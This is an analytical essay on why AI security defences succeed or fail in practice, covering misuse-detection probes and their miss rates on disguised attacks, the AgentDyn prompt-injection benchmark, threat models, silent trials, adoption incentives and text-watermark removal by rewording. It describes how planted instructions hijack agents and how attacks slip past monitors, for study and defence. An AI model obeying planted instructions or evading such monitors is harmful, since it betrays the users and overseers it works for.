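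The team set the threshold by weighting errors at 50 for flagging ordinary traffic, 5 for missing an attack and 2 for flagging a harmless security question. One extra percentage point of false alarms on ordinary traffic therefore counted as much as ten extra points of missed attacks.

Because attacks are rare, these weights still penalize a missed attack far more than a false alarm. In the earlier hypothetical service with 100 million exchanges a day, of which 1,000 are harmful, one percentage point of false alarms is about a million exchanges, while ten points of missed attacks is 100. Each missed attack would therefore count as much as 10,000 false alarms. Plain accuracy on a test set with equal numbers of harmful and harmless prompts would hide this difference, because it counts both errors equally.

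Because harmless security questions had low weight, the chosen probe flagged 6.7% of short security questions but 0.7% of short ordinary prompts. Security professionals would therefore get many more false alarms than other users.

The probes cost less than a ten-thousandth as much to run as the language-model classifiers, and the best probes had similar overall error rates. Google's team also tested a cascade in which a probe classifies the clear cases and Gemini 2.5 Flash classifies the uncertain ones. The cascade made fewer weighted errors than Flash alone at about a fiftieth of the cost. The saving is too large to be due to chance, but the gain in accuracy may not be real because the error bars are wide.

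Even with the new design, the chosen probe missed 26% of attacks spread over several turns and 42% of attacks that another model had rewritten to disguise them. Flash missed 14% and 21%, respectively. The tests covered only what users send to Gemini, not its replies.

Even a good set of tests becomes less informative when designers optimise against it. Kramár and colleagues generated about 2,500 probe designs with AlphaEvolve, a Google system in which a language model repeatedly rewrites a program to improve its score. The best designs improved less on new test data than their scores during the search had suggested. Some of the apparent progress was luck, because a design's score varies with the random numbers used to start its training.

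### Agents that have to change their plans

Tests of defences against prompt injection are often unrealistic too, since a defence can do well by ignoring everything the agent reads. *AgentDyn* (Li, Wen and colleagues, 2026) reports that only six of the 97 tasks in the AgentDojo benchmark require the agent to make a new plan along the way. On a real website, many of the instructions an agent finds are useful, such as an instruction on a checkout page to log in first.

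Li and colleagues wrote 60 tasks involving shopping, software projects and everyday errands. Every task requires the agent to change its plan and to follow at least one helpful instruction it finds while working. The tasks take about seven steps on average, twice as many as those in AgentDojo. Li and colleagues paired the tasks with attacks to make 560 test cases. The results below are for agents using OpenAI's GPT-4o.

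| Defence | Tasks completed, no attack | Tasks completed, under attack | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 53.3% | 55.5% | 37.8% |
| Prompt Sandwiching | 63.3% | 56.1% | 31.2% |
| Spotlighting | 55.0% | 52.2% | 27.6% |
| PromptGuard2 | 60.0% | 20.8% | 27.2% |
| DRIFT | 30.0% | 27.1% | 0.8% |
| PIGuard | 10.0% | 1.5% | 1.7% |
| Tool Filter | 8.3% | 4.9% | 4.2% |
| Progent | 6.7% | 5.8% | 1.7% |
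| ProtectAI | 0% | 0.6% | 0.9% |
| CaMeL | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Prompt Sandwiching repeats the user's request after each tool call, and Spotlighting puts special markers around untrusted text. Both kept the agent useful but stopped few attacks.

PIGuard and ProtectAI, two classifiers that look for planted instructions, blocked nearly all ordinary work because they couldn't distinguish planted instructions from helpful ones. PromptGuard2, a third classifier, did little harm until an attack occurred. It then discarded the whole document or web page containing the planted instruction, including information the agent needed, so an attacker who couldn't take over the agent might still be able to stop it from working.

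Before the agent starts, Tool Filter removes tools that look irrelevant, and it often removed one that the agent later needed. Progent had trouble assigning permissions across a large set of tools, and its mistakes accumulated until it had blocked almost everything. DRIFT can revise its restrictions during a task, which probably explains why it preserved more than half of the undefended agent's performance.

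The tenth defence, Meta SecAlign, is a version of the open-weight model Llama 3.3 70B that its developers trained to resist planted instructions. With no attack present, it completed 55% of tasks, and 9% of attacks on it succeeded. Li and colleagues consider it the most practical of the ten. But ordinary Llama completed only 10% of the same tasks. Resistance to attacks can't explain this large difference, because there were no attacks to resist. The extra training may also have made the model better at using tools, or the test setup may have suited it better.

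CaMeL scored zero on AgentDyn partly because every task requires something its fixed plans can't do. Li and colleagues also told agents to finish without asking the user for confirmation, which removes the approvals that strict defences rely on. AgentDojo has too few tasks that fixed plans can't handle to reveal the problem, but AgentDyn has only such tasks, so its results can't be used to predict how well CaMeL would pay routine invoices. Application builders need to know what share of their own tasks are like AgentDyn's.

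Li and colleagues acknowledge that their attacks are weak against the newest models. They focused on older models partly because newer ones were probably trained on the standard attack. They report that the defences still did badly with GPT-5.1 and Claude 4.5. Some of the researchers helped create PIGuard and DRIFT and so had an interest in the outcome, although PIGuard did poorly.

### Attackers who try again

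Many published defences have failed once attackers adapted to them. A test with a fixed set of attacks can't reveal this weakness, because nobody revises the attacks when they fail.

Reporting a defence's success rate per attempt makes results in papers even less predictive of results in use. If a defence stops 99% of attempts, and each attempt is independent, an attacker who tries 100 times has a 63% chance of getting through at least once. The developer therefore needs to know how many attempts an attacker can make before the company closes the account. That number depends on the rest of the product, which a test of the defence alone doesn't cover.

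### Assumed and real attackers

Researchers can also assume attackers are more powerful than real ones. Much of the earlier work on machine-learning security studied attackers who compute gradients to find which small changes to an input would most affect the model's answer. Computing gradients exactly requires the model's weights. At a research seminar in 2022, people from industry objected that "real attackers guess".

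In *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* (2023), Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues found no incident involving gradients in a public database of AI failures. They then obtained data from a security company whose deep-learning system detects phishing websites. In July 2022, the system gave uncertain results for about 9,000 phishing pages, most of which were simply unlike anything in its training data. They also published screenshots of 100 pages that used evasive tricks, which had been known for decades.

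This is good evidence that simple tricks work, but weaker evidence that nobody uses sophisticated ones. The sample contained only pages on which the detector had low confidence, so it would have excluded any attack good enough to produce a wrong result with high confidence. Apruzzese and colleagues conceded that they could not yet prove the claim in their title.

Researchers usually test a single model, while companies deploy whole systems. Facebook's spam detection, for example, has several layers, and the early ones block large-scale attacks, such as those that send thousands of trial messages. Few messages reach the deep-learning model in the last layer, so an attack that works well against that model alone in a paper might be blocked by the first layer in practice.

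In *Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security*, Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues (2023) surveyed 271 people who worked with AI. They asked what outsiders could reach in the participants' systems, then compared the answers with the assumptions in research papers.

- In *poisoning*, an attacker corrupts the training data. Of 16 papers on it in an earlier review, 13 assumed control of 10–30% of the data. Fewer than 11% of participants took that share of their data from public sources, where an outsider might be able to alter it.
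- In *evasion*, an attacker changes an input to get a wrong answer. Only 4.1% of participants gave outsiders access to both the model itself and its inputs, which the strongest version requires. About 35% allowed a version that needs only the inputs and answers.
- Papers on copying a model through its answers usually assumed between 100 and 100,000 queries. Most systems that outsiders could query allowed either fewer than 100 or an unlimited number.

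Grosse and colleagues concluded that researchers often assume attackers have more access than they really do, but all six types of attack in the survey were still possible against some real systems. The figures are from 2023, before many products ran on today's open-weight models. An attacker who can find out which open-weight model a product uses can now download that model and study it.

### Costs that tests leave out

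A defence that blocks all work gets a perfect security score because it blocks every attack too. AgentDyn accounts for this by also reporting completed tasks, but a developer still has to decide how much lost work to accept.

Let *q* be the share of tasks that somebody attacks, *L* the loss from a successful attack and *V* the value of a completed task. If attacks are rare, a defence is worth using when

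*q* × (fall in attack success rate) × *L* > (fall in completion rate) × *V*

With GPT-4o, DRIFT lowers the attack success rate by 37 percentage points and the task completion rate by 23.3 points. Suppose a completed task is worth $1 and somebody attacks one task in 10,000. The defence is then worth using only if a successful attack costs more than about $6,300. That is plausible for an agent that can make bank transfers, but not for one that looks for restaurants. If somebody attacks one task in 100, the threshold drops to about $63. No benchmark can provide the attack rate, because it depends on who wants to attack the product.

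Researchers rarely report how much money or human effort an attack or defence takes. Apruzzese and colleagues reviewed 88 papers on attacks and defences from four leading security conferences between 2019 and 2021. Only three gave a cost in money, and none counted human effort. Papers on attacks usually counted queries to the model, and papers on defences measured lost performance.

The number of queries an attack uses can be a poor measure of the effort it takes. In a 2021 contest to get phishing pages past a detector, the winning team used 320 queries but was the last to submit. The third-place team used 608 and was the first. Judged by queries alone, the winners' attack took less effort, but they may well have spent more time on it.

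Evaluations may make a defence or an attack look stronger than it is when they leave out the human work involved, such as staff reviewing the defence's alarms or experts spending weeks on the attack.

### Is non-adoption a sound filter?

If published tests are this unreliable, companies may be right to ignore many of the defences that do well on them. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) argues this about software that detects intruders on a computer network, where real attackers can't see the model's gradients. Most defences against gradient attacks would therefore use a lot of resources and achieve little.

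AgentDyn gives some support to the view that companies are sometimes right to hold back a safety technique. Putting ProtectAI or Tool Filter around a general assistant would have made it nearly useless. Google's experience with probes also supports this view. A probe that averaged its scores would have been bad to ship, and Google deployed probes after its researchers had worked on the problem.

Companies also seem to add protections in response to threats. Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues (2022) surveyed 139 practitioners for *Machine Learning Security in Industry* and found that organisations had more protections if they had experienced an attack or thought one likely. Only five participants described an incident specifically involving machine learning, and two of them doubted that it was deliberate. Another reported that workers labelling training data felt threatened by automation and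 had stalled or sabotaged the work. Participants worried more about ordinary problems such as data leaks and access control.

But the survey counted general measures, such as documentation and incident response plans, as protections. It therefore shows that worried organisations do more, but not whether they choose the right defences over the wrong ones.

Many companies never test the defences they fail to adopt, which is the main objection to the view that non-adoption is a sound filter for weak defences. In *Security is not my field, I'm a stats guy*, Mink, Kaur and colleagues (2023) interviewed 21 data scientists and engineers. Only one had proactively checked a model for vulnerability to attack, and none monitored their deployed models for attacks. None knew of any ready-made defence, although many said they would look for one in the software they already used.

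Some had also misunderstood the threat. One worked for a company whose models outsiders could query, but thought an attacker would have to break into its internal systems to fool the models. Another, at an organisation with sensitive financial data, trusted the ordinary security team to stop any attack, even though a customer might be able to extract private data just by asking the model questions.

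*Adversarial Machine Learning* (2020) reports similar confusion in interviews with 28 organisations. Many security analysts assumed that popular machine-learning libraries were already protected against attacks. Only six of the organisations, all large companies or government bodies, were ready to assign staff to the problem.

A lack of reported incidents is weak evidence that models don't need monitoring. A company that doesn't monitor its models may not notice an attack, so it reports none, and other companies conclude that they don't need to monitor either.

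Some of Mink and colleagues' interviewees had sensible reasons for not using defences. One thought that adequate protection would require several experts and cost millions of dollars a year. Another said a bank would not accept less accurate predictions, because accuracy was directly worth money. They may have been right, but they had only estimated these costs. Google's engineers had also expected bounds checks to be too slow, but found otherwise when they measured them.

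Newer surveys do little to settle the matter. *Comparative Insights on Adversarial Machine Learning from Industry and Academia* (Kakkad, Chung and colleagues, 2026) found that professionals with a security background were more concerned about attacks on AI, while a machine learning background made no clear difference. But the study had only 12 participants, recruited around 2023. *Expanding ML-Documentation Standards For Better Security* (2025) summarises earlier studies in which researchers mostly worked on evasion while practitioners worried more about poisoning and stolen models.

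*From Chasing Ghosts to Missed Attacks* (2026) describes interviews in which people who work in security operations and use language models recommended safeguards they didn't use. Nearly all of them suggested having the model look up documents before answering, to reduce invented answers, but only one reported doing it. Some recommended running models on a company's own machines to prevent data leaks, but used commercial cloud models themselves.

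A company's decision not to adopt a defence is informative if the company has tested it on its own system. The largest AI developers can do this, so their refusals deserve some weight, though they may consider only their own costs. When an ordinary company has never run a test, its failure to adopt a defence is very little evidence about whether the defence works. Most of the surveys covered people building predictive models for sales, finance or manufacturing, so they are only a rough guide to the companies now building agents.

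Researchers may be neglecting the defences that companies use. Wang and colleagues compared 59 papers with 21 products and 26 security plug-ins, and found that the defences in common use received little research attention. Companies rely on permission prompts, for instance, so a better-designed prompt might prevent more harm than another defence that no product is ready for.

### Silent trials

Both sides of this argument should want defences tested on real traffic. In a silent trial, a company runs the defence on live requests and records what the defence would have blocked, without blocking anything. Anthropic ran its newer filter this way for a month. Google took a step in the same direction by using stored traffic, although this method can't measure how much delay a defence adds when the service is busy.

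Silent trials measure false alarms very well. A busy service handles thousands of exchanges in moments, and if a filter flags none of 6,000 randomly chosen harmless ones, the company can be about 95% confident that the true false alarm rate is below 0.05%.

A trial that runs a filter on real traffic without blocking anything is a poor way to measure missed attacks. Suppose 1,000 of 100 million exchanges are harmful and the filter misses 50. If staff read 10,000 randomly chosen exchanges that the filter allowed, they would have about a 1 in 200 chance of finding any of the missed attacks. The company therefore has to plant its own attacks. These must include new ones by people who know how the defence works, because real attackers have no reason to adapt while nothing is blocking them.

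Running a defence silently works better for filters and probes than for defences that control an agent's plan. If CaMeL ran silently, it could record the first step it would have stopped, but not what the agent or user would have done next. To find out, a company would have to give the defence to a small, randomly chosen group of consenting users and compare their completed tasks, delays and approvals with everyone else's. It could start with tasks where mistakes are easy to reverse.

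The company should also decide in advance what results would persuade it to adopt the defence. For a filter, it might require fewer than one false alarm in 2,000 ordinary exchanges, at most 2% extra computation and success against 90% of the planted attacks. Otherwise, the team that built the defence and any team that dislikes it can always pick out a number that supports their view. The company could publish the results, including failures, without releasing any of its users' conversations. This would help other companies decide whether to run their own trials.

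## Incentives: who pays for a defence and who benefits

A company can learn from a silent trial how much harm a defence would prevent, but it may still have no financial reason to prevent that harm. Much of the harm may fall on people who are neither its owners nor its customers.

### When someone else bears the harm

Anderson and Moore's *The Economics of Information Security* (2006) argues that bad incentives cause security failures at least as often as bad design does. Systems are especially likely to fail when the people guarding them don't suffer from the failure. The paper compares insecure computers to air pollution, because their owners bear only part of the harm the computers do.

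In 2000 the economist Hal Varian used this idea to explain why people spent so little on antivirus software. A typical virus at the time used its victim's computer to attack the website of a company such as Microsoft. A sensible person might pay $20 to stop a virus from wiping their own disk, but not to protect Microsoft. Unlike Herley's users, who rejected advice that wasn't worth their time, these computer owners would have rejected protection even if its total benefit to everyone was well above its price.

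Whether a company bears the harm also affects how well it runs its defences. American banks generally had to refund a customer who disputed a card transaction, unless they could show that the customer was cheating. British banks could usually refuse by insisting that their cash machines were secure. Yet the British banks spent more on security and suffered more fraud. Anderson and Moore think staff became careless because they knew nobody would take complaints seriously. An AI developer could likewise pay for a monitor and then fail to follow up its alerts.

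### A worked example with a rival

Suppose a defence costs $30 million a year and prevents $100 million in expected harm. Society is $70 million better off if the developer adopts it. A developer that would bear 10% of the harm saves only $10 million by adopting the defence, so it declines. One that would bear 50% saves $50 million, a net gain of $20 million, so it adopts.

Now suppose the second developer has an identical rival. The defence sometimes blocks legitimate requests, so if only one company adopts it, customers worth $25 million a year in profit move to its rival. The table shows the developer's annual result, compared with neither company adopting.

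| | Rival adopts | Rival declines |
|---|---|---|
| Developer adopts | +$20 million | −$5 million |
| Developer declines | +$25 million | $0 |

The developer is $5 million better off declining the defence, whatever its rival does. The rival faces the same choice, so neither adopts it, although each would be $20 million better off if both did. A penalty of just over $5 million a year for declining would lead both to adopt the defence, even though the defence costs six times as much as the penalty.

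A customer who is wrongly refused can leave only if another company would have answered, so the cost of false alarms (*F* in the adoption condition) depends partly on competitors.

Attackers can switch companies too. If only one company adopts the defence, some people looking for dangerous help will go to the other, so the defence will prevent less than $100 million of harm overall. Anderson and Moore describe a medieval city in which each family guards one stretch of the wall, so the city is only as safe as the laziest family's stretch. Misuse of AI often works the same way, at least when the less protected model is capable enough for what the attacker wants.

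### Buyers who can't see the difference

Competition could also reward safety if customers could recognise it, but the economist George Akerlof showed why that may not happen. In his example, as Anderson and Moore tell it, a town has 50 good used cars for sale, worth $2,000 each, and 50 bad ones, worth $1,000 each. Only the sellers know which are which.

A buyer might offer the average, $1,500. But no one with a good car will sell at that price, so only bad cars remain, and the price falls to about $1,000. The good cars go unsold, even though buyers would pay $2,000 for a car they knew was good.

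Software buyers have the same problem, and often even the seller doesn't know how secure a program is. Companies therefore compete on things customers can see, such as new features and an early release. A company trying to make its platform dominant also has to please the developers who build on it, and strict security makes their work harder. This may be one reason so many agent platforms leave their guardrails optional.

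A business choosing an AI agent can judge its speed and writing in an afternoon, but not how often a prompt injection would succeed. Public documents help little because the AI Agent Index found no information for more than half of its safety entries. Gray Swan's attack tests on GPT-6 Astra are more useful, but a buyer would need results from the same tests on competing agents to compare them.

The comparison with used cars is imperfect because a business pays for AI services month by month and can leave after a bad experience, so a developer has a reputation to protect. This incentive works better for common failures than for rare disasters, which give customers few chances to learn.

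Insurance is another possible answer, because an insurer can study many companies and charge the safer ones less. But Anderson and Moore found the market for insurance against cyberattacks underdeveloped in 2006, partly because one flaw in popular software can produce claims from many customers at once. A new attack on a popular AI model could likewise produce simultaneous claims from many companies that build on it.

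### How a text watermark works

Text watermarking is a good test of the incentive argument because it costs so little to run. A language model usually has several reasonable choices for the next word. In an example from Anthropic's *How Claude’s text watermark works* (2026), the word after "The weather today was cold and…" could be "overcast" or "grey". The model normally uses a random number to choose.

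*A Watermark for Large Language Models* (Kirchenbauer, Geiping et al., 2023) proposed a simple way to leave a pattern in a model's word choices. Before the model generates each token, software picks a random set of "green" tokens and makes the model slightly more likely to use them. A detector can later work out which tokens were green at each point and count how many the text contains.

Suppose half of all tokens are green at any point. An unmarked passage of 200 tokens should contain about 100 green ones, give or take about seven. Fewer than one in 50,000 unmarked passages would contain 130 or more, so chance is a very poor explanation for a count that high. Watermarks work badly on short texts because the same proportion is much more likely to occur by chance. An unmarked passage of 20 tokens would contain 13 or more green ones about 13% of the time.

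Anthropic uses a version of Google's SynthID-Text, a watermark that changes only the source of the randomness in a model's word choices. A secret key and the few preceding words determine each choice. Overall, each word still comes up as often as it otherwise would, but anyone with the key can check whether a passage fits the choices the key would have produced. The watermark is harder to detect when only one word is correct, as in much of mathematics and computer code.

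This takes no extra tokens and has a negligible effect on speed, according to Anthropic. Running cost (*R*) is therefore close to zero.

### The tool OpenAI didn't release

OpenAI had a working text watermark long before it used one. In August 2024, the Wall Street Journal reported that the company had debated the watermark for about two years and that it had been ready for about one. The Journal quoted someone familiar with the project as saying that releasing it was "just a matter of pressing a button" (quoted in OODA Loop's *There’s a Tool to Catch Students Cheating With ChatGPT*).

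Willison (2024) quotes the Journal's account of two surveys OpenAI ran in April 2023. People worldwide supported an AI detection tool by four to one. But 69% of ChatGPT users expected such technology to lead to false accusations, and nearly 30% said they would use ChatGPT less if it added watermarks and a rival didn't. Willison concluded that a watermark would put a company at a disadvantage without achieving much, since determined cheats could use another model.

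The second survey describes almost the same situation as the table above. OpenAI would have lost users to a rival, while most of the benefit would have gone to other people, such as teachers. The survey doesn't measure how much business OpenAI would have lost, because people often threaten to leave a product and then stay, and "use less" could mean anything from one fewer essay to none at all.

OpenAI's public explanation, in *Understanding the source of what we see and hear online* (2024), was about the technology and its side effects. Someone could remove the watermark by translating the text or having another model reword it. The tool might also stigmatise people who use AI to help them write in a second language. Even a low rate of false positives would produce many false accusations across a large volume of text.

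Later tests support much of this. *OpenAI text watermark detection drops to 17% after 25% of words change* (Rijo, 2026) reports results for OpenAI's newer watermark, textGrain. At a false positive rate of 1%, the detector caught about 80% of 200-token passages on psychology and 95% of 400-token ones. Changing a quarter of the words reduced detection to 17%.

Suppose a school checks 1,000 answers of about 200 tokens each, and ChatGPT wrote 100 of them. At those rates, the detector would catch about 80 of the 100 and wrongly flag nine of the 900 answers students wrote. About one flag in ten would be false, which is far too many if a flag alone is enough to punish a student.

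OpenAI therefore had both technical and commercial reasons to wait, and outsiders can't tell which mattered more. But the technical problems remained when the company started watermarking text in the European Union in October 2026. OpenAI's *Our approach to EU text provenance rules* describes that decision as a response to the EU's AI Act, which requires companies to make AI-generated text identifiable by machine.

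### Why Google went first

Google put SynthID-Text into its Gemini chatbots in 2024. *Watermarking text in LLM outputs* quotes Google as saying that, to its knowledge, this was the first large-scale use of a text watermark. Before publishing the method, Google tested it on part of Gemini's live traffic and found no statistically significant difference in users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. People who compared watermarked and unwatermarked answers side by side also saw no difference in quality.

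Google measured whether the watermark made answers worse, which addressed one commercial worry. But the users in OpenAI's survey were worried about what other people might do with a detector. A student could be happy with the quality of a watermarked essay and still prefer a chatbot that didn't mark it.

Google probably had less to lose than OpenAI. ChatGPT was the market leader and OpenAI's main product, whereas Google earned most of its money from other products. Because it runs a search engine, Google may also have had its own uses for recognising machine-written text. These are guesses about Google's motives, but they fit the two companies' opposite decisions about similar technology.

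### Where the companies stand in late 2026

Text watermarking is no longer rare among leading developers, although it seemed rare when the AI Agent Index gathered its data at the end of 2025. InfoQ (2026) reports that Google uses SynthID-Text in Gemini and has released the code for others to use.

Anthropic watermarks text from Claude models launched since August 2, 2026, and plans to do the same for older models. It applies the watermark worldwide because it doesn't yet have a durable way to limit it to one region. It has also promised a detector that other software can use.

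OpenAI has taken a narrower approach, announcing in October that ChatGPT and Codex would watermark eligible text in the EU within weeks. Customers using its developer interface can turn the watermark on in any region, but it is off by default. Only approved researchers and expert organisations can apply to use the detector, so an ordinary teacher still can't use it to check an essay.

OpenAI treats images and sound differently from text. *Advancing content provenance for a safer, more transparent AI ecosystem* (2026) describes how OpenAI added Google's SynthID watermark to images in May and to audio in July, and gave the public a tool to check both. The difference is partly technical, since rewording a text is easier than removing a good watermark from a picture. But customers also seem less likely to mind these watermarks, because people pass off AI essays as their own every day and fewer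 have a reason to do that with a picture.

In Europe, a legal duty to mark AI output adds outside pressure (*P*). Jonniaux (2026), in *AI Act*, reports that the duty would apply to ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude from December 2. Elsewhere, the difference between Claude and ChatGPT creates a natural test of OpenAI's survey, because an American student who dislikes watermarks can use ChatGPT instead of a new Claude model. If few people switch, OpenAI's fear of losing users was exaggerated.

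### Why researchers publish so many attacks

Researchers have incentives too. Zhang collected the papers cited in 16 overviews of AI security and, after removing duplicates, counted 644 on attacks and 518 on defences, a ratio of 1.24 to 1.

| Where the papers appeared | Attack papers | Defence papers | Attacks per defence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security conferences and journals | 189 | 90 | 2.10 |
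| AI conferences and journals | 332 | 297 | 1.12 |

The average for AI covers large differences between conferences. Defences outnumbered attacks at NeurIPS and ICML, two leading machine-learning conferences, but there were 4.6 attacks for each defence at CVPR, a leading computer-vision conference.

These figures depend heavily on which overviews Zhang chose. Before duplicates are removed, the ratio is 1.4, but it falls to 1.1 without one overview of attacks that use only a model's inputs and outputs, and rises to 1.9 without one on certified robustness. The overviews also cover security and privacy rather than AI safety as a whole. The evidence that security conferences favour attacks is stronger, because all four of the largest do.

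Zhang's main explanation is that an attack is easier to turn into a paper than a defence. An attack needs to work only once, perhaps against one version of one model under favourable conditions, and every new model is a new target. Reviewers expect a defence to work against many models and against attackers who adapt to it, without making the model much worse. A defence can also interfere with another protection, for example by making a model harder to fool but less private. A defence paper loses much of its value if somebody later breaks the defence, but an attack paper can remain interesting after the developer fixes the fault.

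Some imbalance may be healthy, since researchers have to know how a system fails before they can protect it. Zhang replies that the gap should then shrink as a field matures, but it grew between 2017 and 2022. (It appears to narrow after that, probably because overviews haven't caught up with newer papers.)

The strongest objection Zhang considers is that the field needs people to turn existing defences into something companies can use, rather than more defence papers. Zhang accepts that this may be right in some areas, but argues that if all the work happens privately inside companies, nobody else can learn from it or check it.

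Google's probes and its C++ bounds checks both used old ideas that mostly needed practical work before they could ship. Other techniques still need more research. Unlearning, for example, doesn't yet work reliably, and engineering alone won't make a company want a defence that fails.

Academic rewards don't suit either kind of work well. Removing one unnecessary check from a C++ library, as Google did, could save a large company a lot of money, but it would provide little material for a research paper.

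### Safety findings that stay private

Published papers also omit the safety research that companies keep private. *On closed-door AI safety research* collects accounts from current and former employees of the large developers, and the accounts don't all agree. Calvin French-Owen wrote in July 2025 that most of OpenAI's safety work was unpublished. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, said he had met resistance to publishing research that drew attention to extreme risks. Leo Gao, an OpenAI researcher, said the company published most of its work on those risks.

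The Financial Times reported that Google DeepMind had introduced a six-month embargo on "strategic" papers about generative AI. A researcher at Anthropic described a policy of publishing safety research even if it hurt the company commercially, though not everything got published.

A company could have commercial reasons to keep a safety technique secret. It might want to be the only one selling a safe model, or to be ready before its competitors if the law gets stricter. It might also prefer not to publish a technique that works but costs too much to use, because people would ask why the company wasn't using it. If that happens, outsiders will tend to underestimate how many good defences go unused.

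Self-driving cars provide the closest comparison. In a 2025 study of why their makers share so little crash data, employees said that safety knowledge gave their companies a competitive edge, and one called the data "the new gold". But a car company must show that its cars are safe before it can put them on the road. Safety knowledge is therefore much closer to being its product, and a chatbot developer has less to gain by hiding what it knows.

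The same essay acknowledges that ordinary reasons probably explain most unpublished work. Writing a good paper takes time, and some findings would help attackers. Anthropic and Google have also published detailed accounts of the filters and probes they use, including their failures. In March 2025, Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and Microsoft agreed to share information about threats and vulnerabilities through the Frontier Model Forum, though the essay reports no sign that the agreement covered defences.

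### Whether caution puts a developer behind

A more pessimistic argument is that voluntary safety measures could leave the least careful company in the lead. Without regulation, careful companies adopt each new measure and careless ones don't. The measures use computation and delay releases, so the careful companies fall slightly behind. Better models then attract more investment and help their owners build the next models faster, so the gap grows. On this view, safety research could make things worse unless rules require companies to apply it.

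The argument depends on how much the measures slow a company down. Anthropic's newer filter adds about 1% to the cost of running a model. That is unlikely to decide a race, but months of extra testing might. The argument also leaves out measures that help a company sell its model. The filters on Fable 5, for example, made a general release possible.

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have some of the most extensive documented safeguards, and they have stayed among the leading AI companies. This is encouraging, but they may be rich enough to afford both safety and speed, while a smaller company might have to choose between them.

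Developers worry about rivals who take more risks. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #109* (Uuk, 2026) describes a July meeting that discussed "marginal-risk" clauses, under which a developer could consider deploying an unsafe model if its competitors had started doing so. The EU's AI Office said that companies could use the clauses only in exceptional circumstances, with proper evidence and procedures. The clauses may make companies more willing to promise safeguards, but one company's carelessness can then give others an excuse to deploy unsafe models.

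### When customers want the defence

The defence could also attract cautious business customers rather than drive customers away. If they were worth the same hypothetical $25 million to the developer, even the developer that would bear only 10% of the harm would gain $35 million from a defence that costs $30 million, so it would adopt the defence.

Security companies have succeeded before with products that benefit a customer even if no one else uses them. Anderson and Moore give the examples of SSH and IPsec, which protect communication between computers. A firm could use them internally and benefit immediately. More secure versions of some of the internet's basic protocols spread much more slowly, because they had little use until many organisations had adopted them.

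Like SSH, a defence against prompt injection is useful from the first day, because it protects a customer's files. Text watermarking is less useful until other chatbots adopt it too. A teacher who finds no watermark in an essay can conclude little from that as long as students can use a chatbot without one.

*On closed-door AI safety research* describes safety and reliability as important selling points, especially with corporate customers. This is plausible, but the paper gives no figures for how many contracts companies win because of safety or how much extra customers will pay for it. Akerlof's problem also limits this incentive to protections that buyers can check, or at least believe in.

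Customers are most likely to pay for a defence when they would be the victims without it. A business whose agent leaks its files can blame the developer, cancel the contract and perhaps sue. Someone harmed by a weapon that a stranger built with an AI's help was probably not the developer's customer. Developers have still added filters to their best models to block help with building such weapons, but customer demand is unlikely to be the main reason.

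## How research reaches the people who build products

A company may want a defence but have nobody who can turn the published version into something it can ship. The software industry had this problem long before AI, and in the 1980s two computer scientists tried to measure the delay.

### Seventeen years on average

*Software Technology Maturation* (Redwine and Riddle, 1985) studied 17 software technologies, most of them from the 1960s and 1970s, including the Unix operating system and formal verification. It used case histories to date each technology's progress through six phases: basic research, concept formation, development, use inside the group that made the technology, use outside that group, and popularisation. Popularisation had two milestones, use by 40% and by 70% of the software community.

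Technologies took 17 years on average to become popular. The fastest took 11 years and the slowest 23. Once a usable version existed, wide availability took another 7.5 years on average.

Pfleeger (1998), in *Understanding and Improving Technology Transfer in Software Engineering*, points out that the study mixes things as different as products, ideas and an Air Force regulation. It also measures spread through the whole software community, although some technologies are useful to only part of it. Accounts also differ on when the 23 years start. Pfleeger counts them from when the concept was formed, while Locklear (2019), in *Software Technology Maturation and Software Security*, counts them from basic research.

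Locklear lists the phase that 14 of the technologies had reached by 1985, and only six had reached the last phase. The 17-year average could not include total times for the other eight, so the true average was probably longer. Redwine and Riddle thought they had too few cases to predict how long a new technology would take.

### Delays for older techniques and AI defences

The table below gives similar dates for eleven techniques in this field. For address randomisation, they are the release dates of the software.

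| Technique | First published | First major product | Wide use | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Non-executable memory | 1961 | 1961, Burroughs 5000 computer | By 2013 | Release date; Szekeres and colleagues |
| Program proof | 1969 | 2009, seL4 kernel | Not reached | Hoare's paper; Trustworthy Systems |
| Static analysis | 1970s, lint | 2002, Coverity | By 2018 at Google | Bessey and colleagues; Sadowski and colleagues |
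| Address randomisation | 2001, PaX project for Linux | 2003, OpenBSD | About 2007, after Linux and Windows Vista | Release dates |
| Safe systems languages | 2002, Cyclone | 2016, Rust in Firefox | From about 2019 in Android's new code | Jim and colleagues; Mozilla; Google |
| Control-flow integrity | 2005 | 2015, Windows | Partial | Abadi and colleagues; Houy and Bartel |
| Linear probes | 2016 | By January 2026, Gemini | Three large developers by September 2026 | Kramár and colleagues; Anthropic; OpenAI |
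| Differentially private training | 2016 | 2025, VaultGemma | Not reached | Google |
| Text watermarking | 2022–23 | 2024, Gemini | Spreading in 2026 | Google; Anthropic; OpenAI |
| Fixed rules against prompt injection | 2023 | 2026, Microsoft's FIDES, as an experiment | Not reached | Microsoft |
| Constitutional Classifiers | January 2025 | May 2025, Claude Opus 4 | Anthropic's recent frontier models | Anthropic |

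Control-flow integrity is one of the best-documented cases of research reaching products. Programs often jump to an address stored in memory, and an attacker who overwrites that address can send the program somewhere else. With control-flow integrity, the compiler works out which functions each jump could properly reach and adds a check before the jump that stops the program if the address isn't one of them.

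*Control-Flow Integrity* (Abadi, Budiu and colleagues, 2005) described its method as efficient and compatible with existing software. But most versions built over the next decade were too slow for general use, according to *Twenty years later* (Houy and Bartel, 2024). Two widely used compilers added the method in 2014, and Windows added it in 2015.

Most programs still lacked the method after a major product adopted it. Houy and Bartel wrote a tool that looks for the added checks in finished programs. It found them in about 29% of Android 13's program files, and in fewer than 1% of those in Ubuntu and Debian, two versions of Linux. The tool may miss up to 17% of protected files, so the true figure for Android could be as high as 35%.

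### How the dates can mislead

The measured length of a delay can depend heavily on the start date. The PaX project mentioned the idea of control-flow integrity in its notes in 2003, according to isopenbsdsecu.re's *Control-flow integrity*. Windows adopted it 12 years after those notes, but only one year after the 2014 compilers.

Probes have the same problem. Researchers introduced linear probes in 2016 to study what neural networks had learned, and only later used them to detect misuse. Kramár and colleagues credit work from 2025 with an earlier probe design meant to handle long inputs. Measured from that work rather than from 2016, Google's delay was about a year instead of ten.

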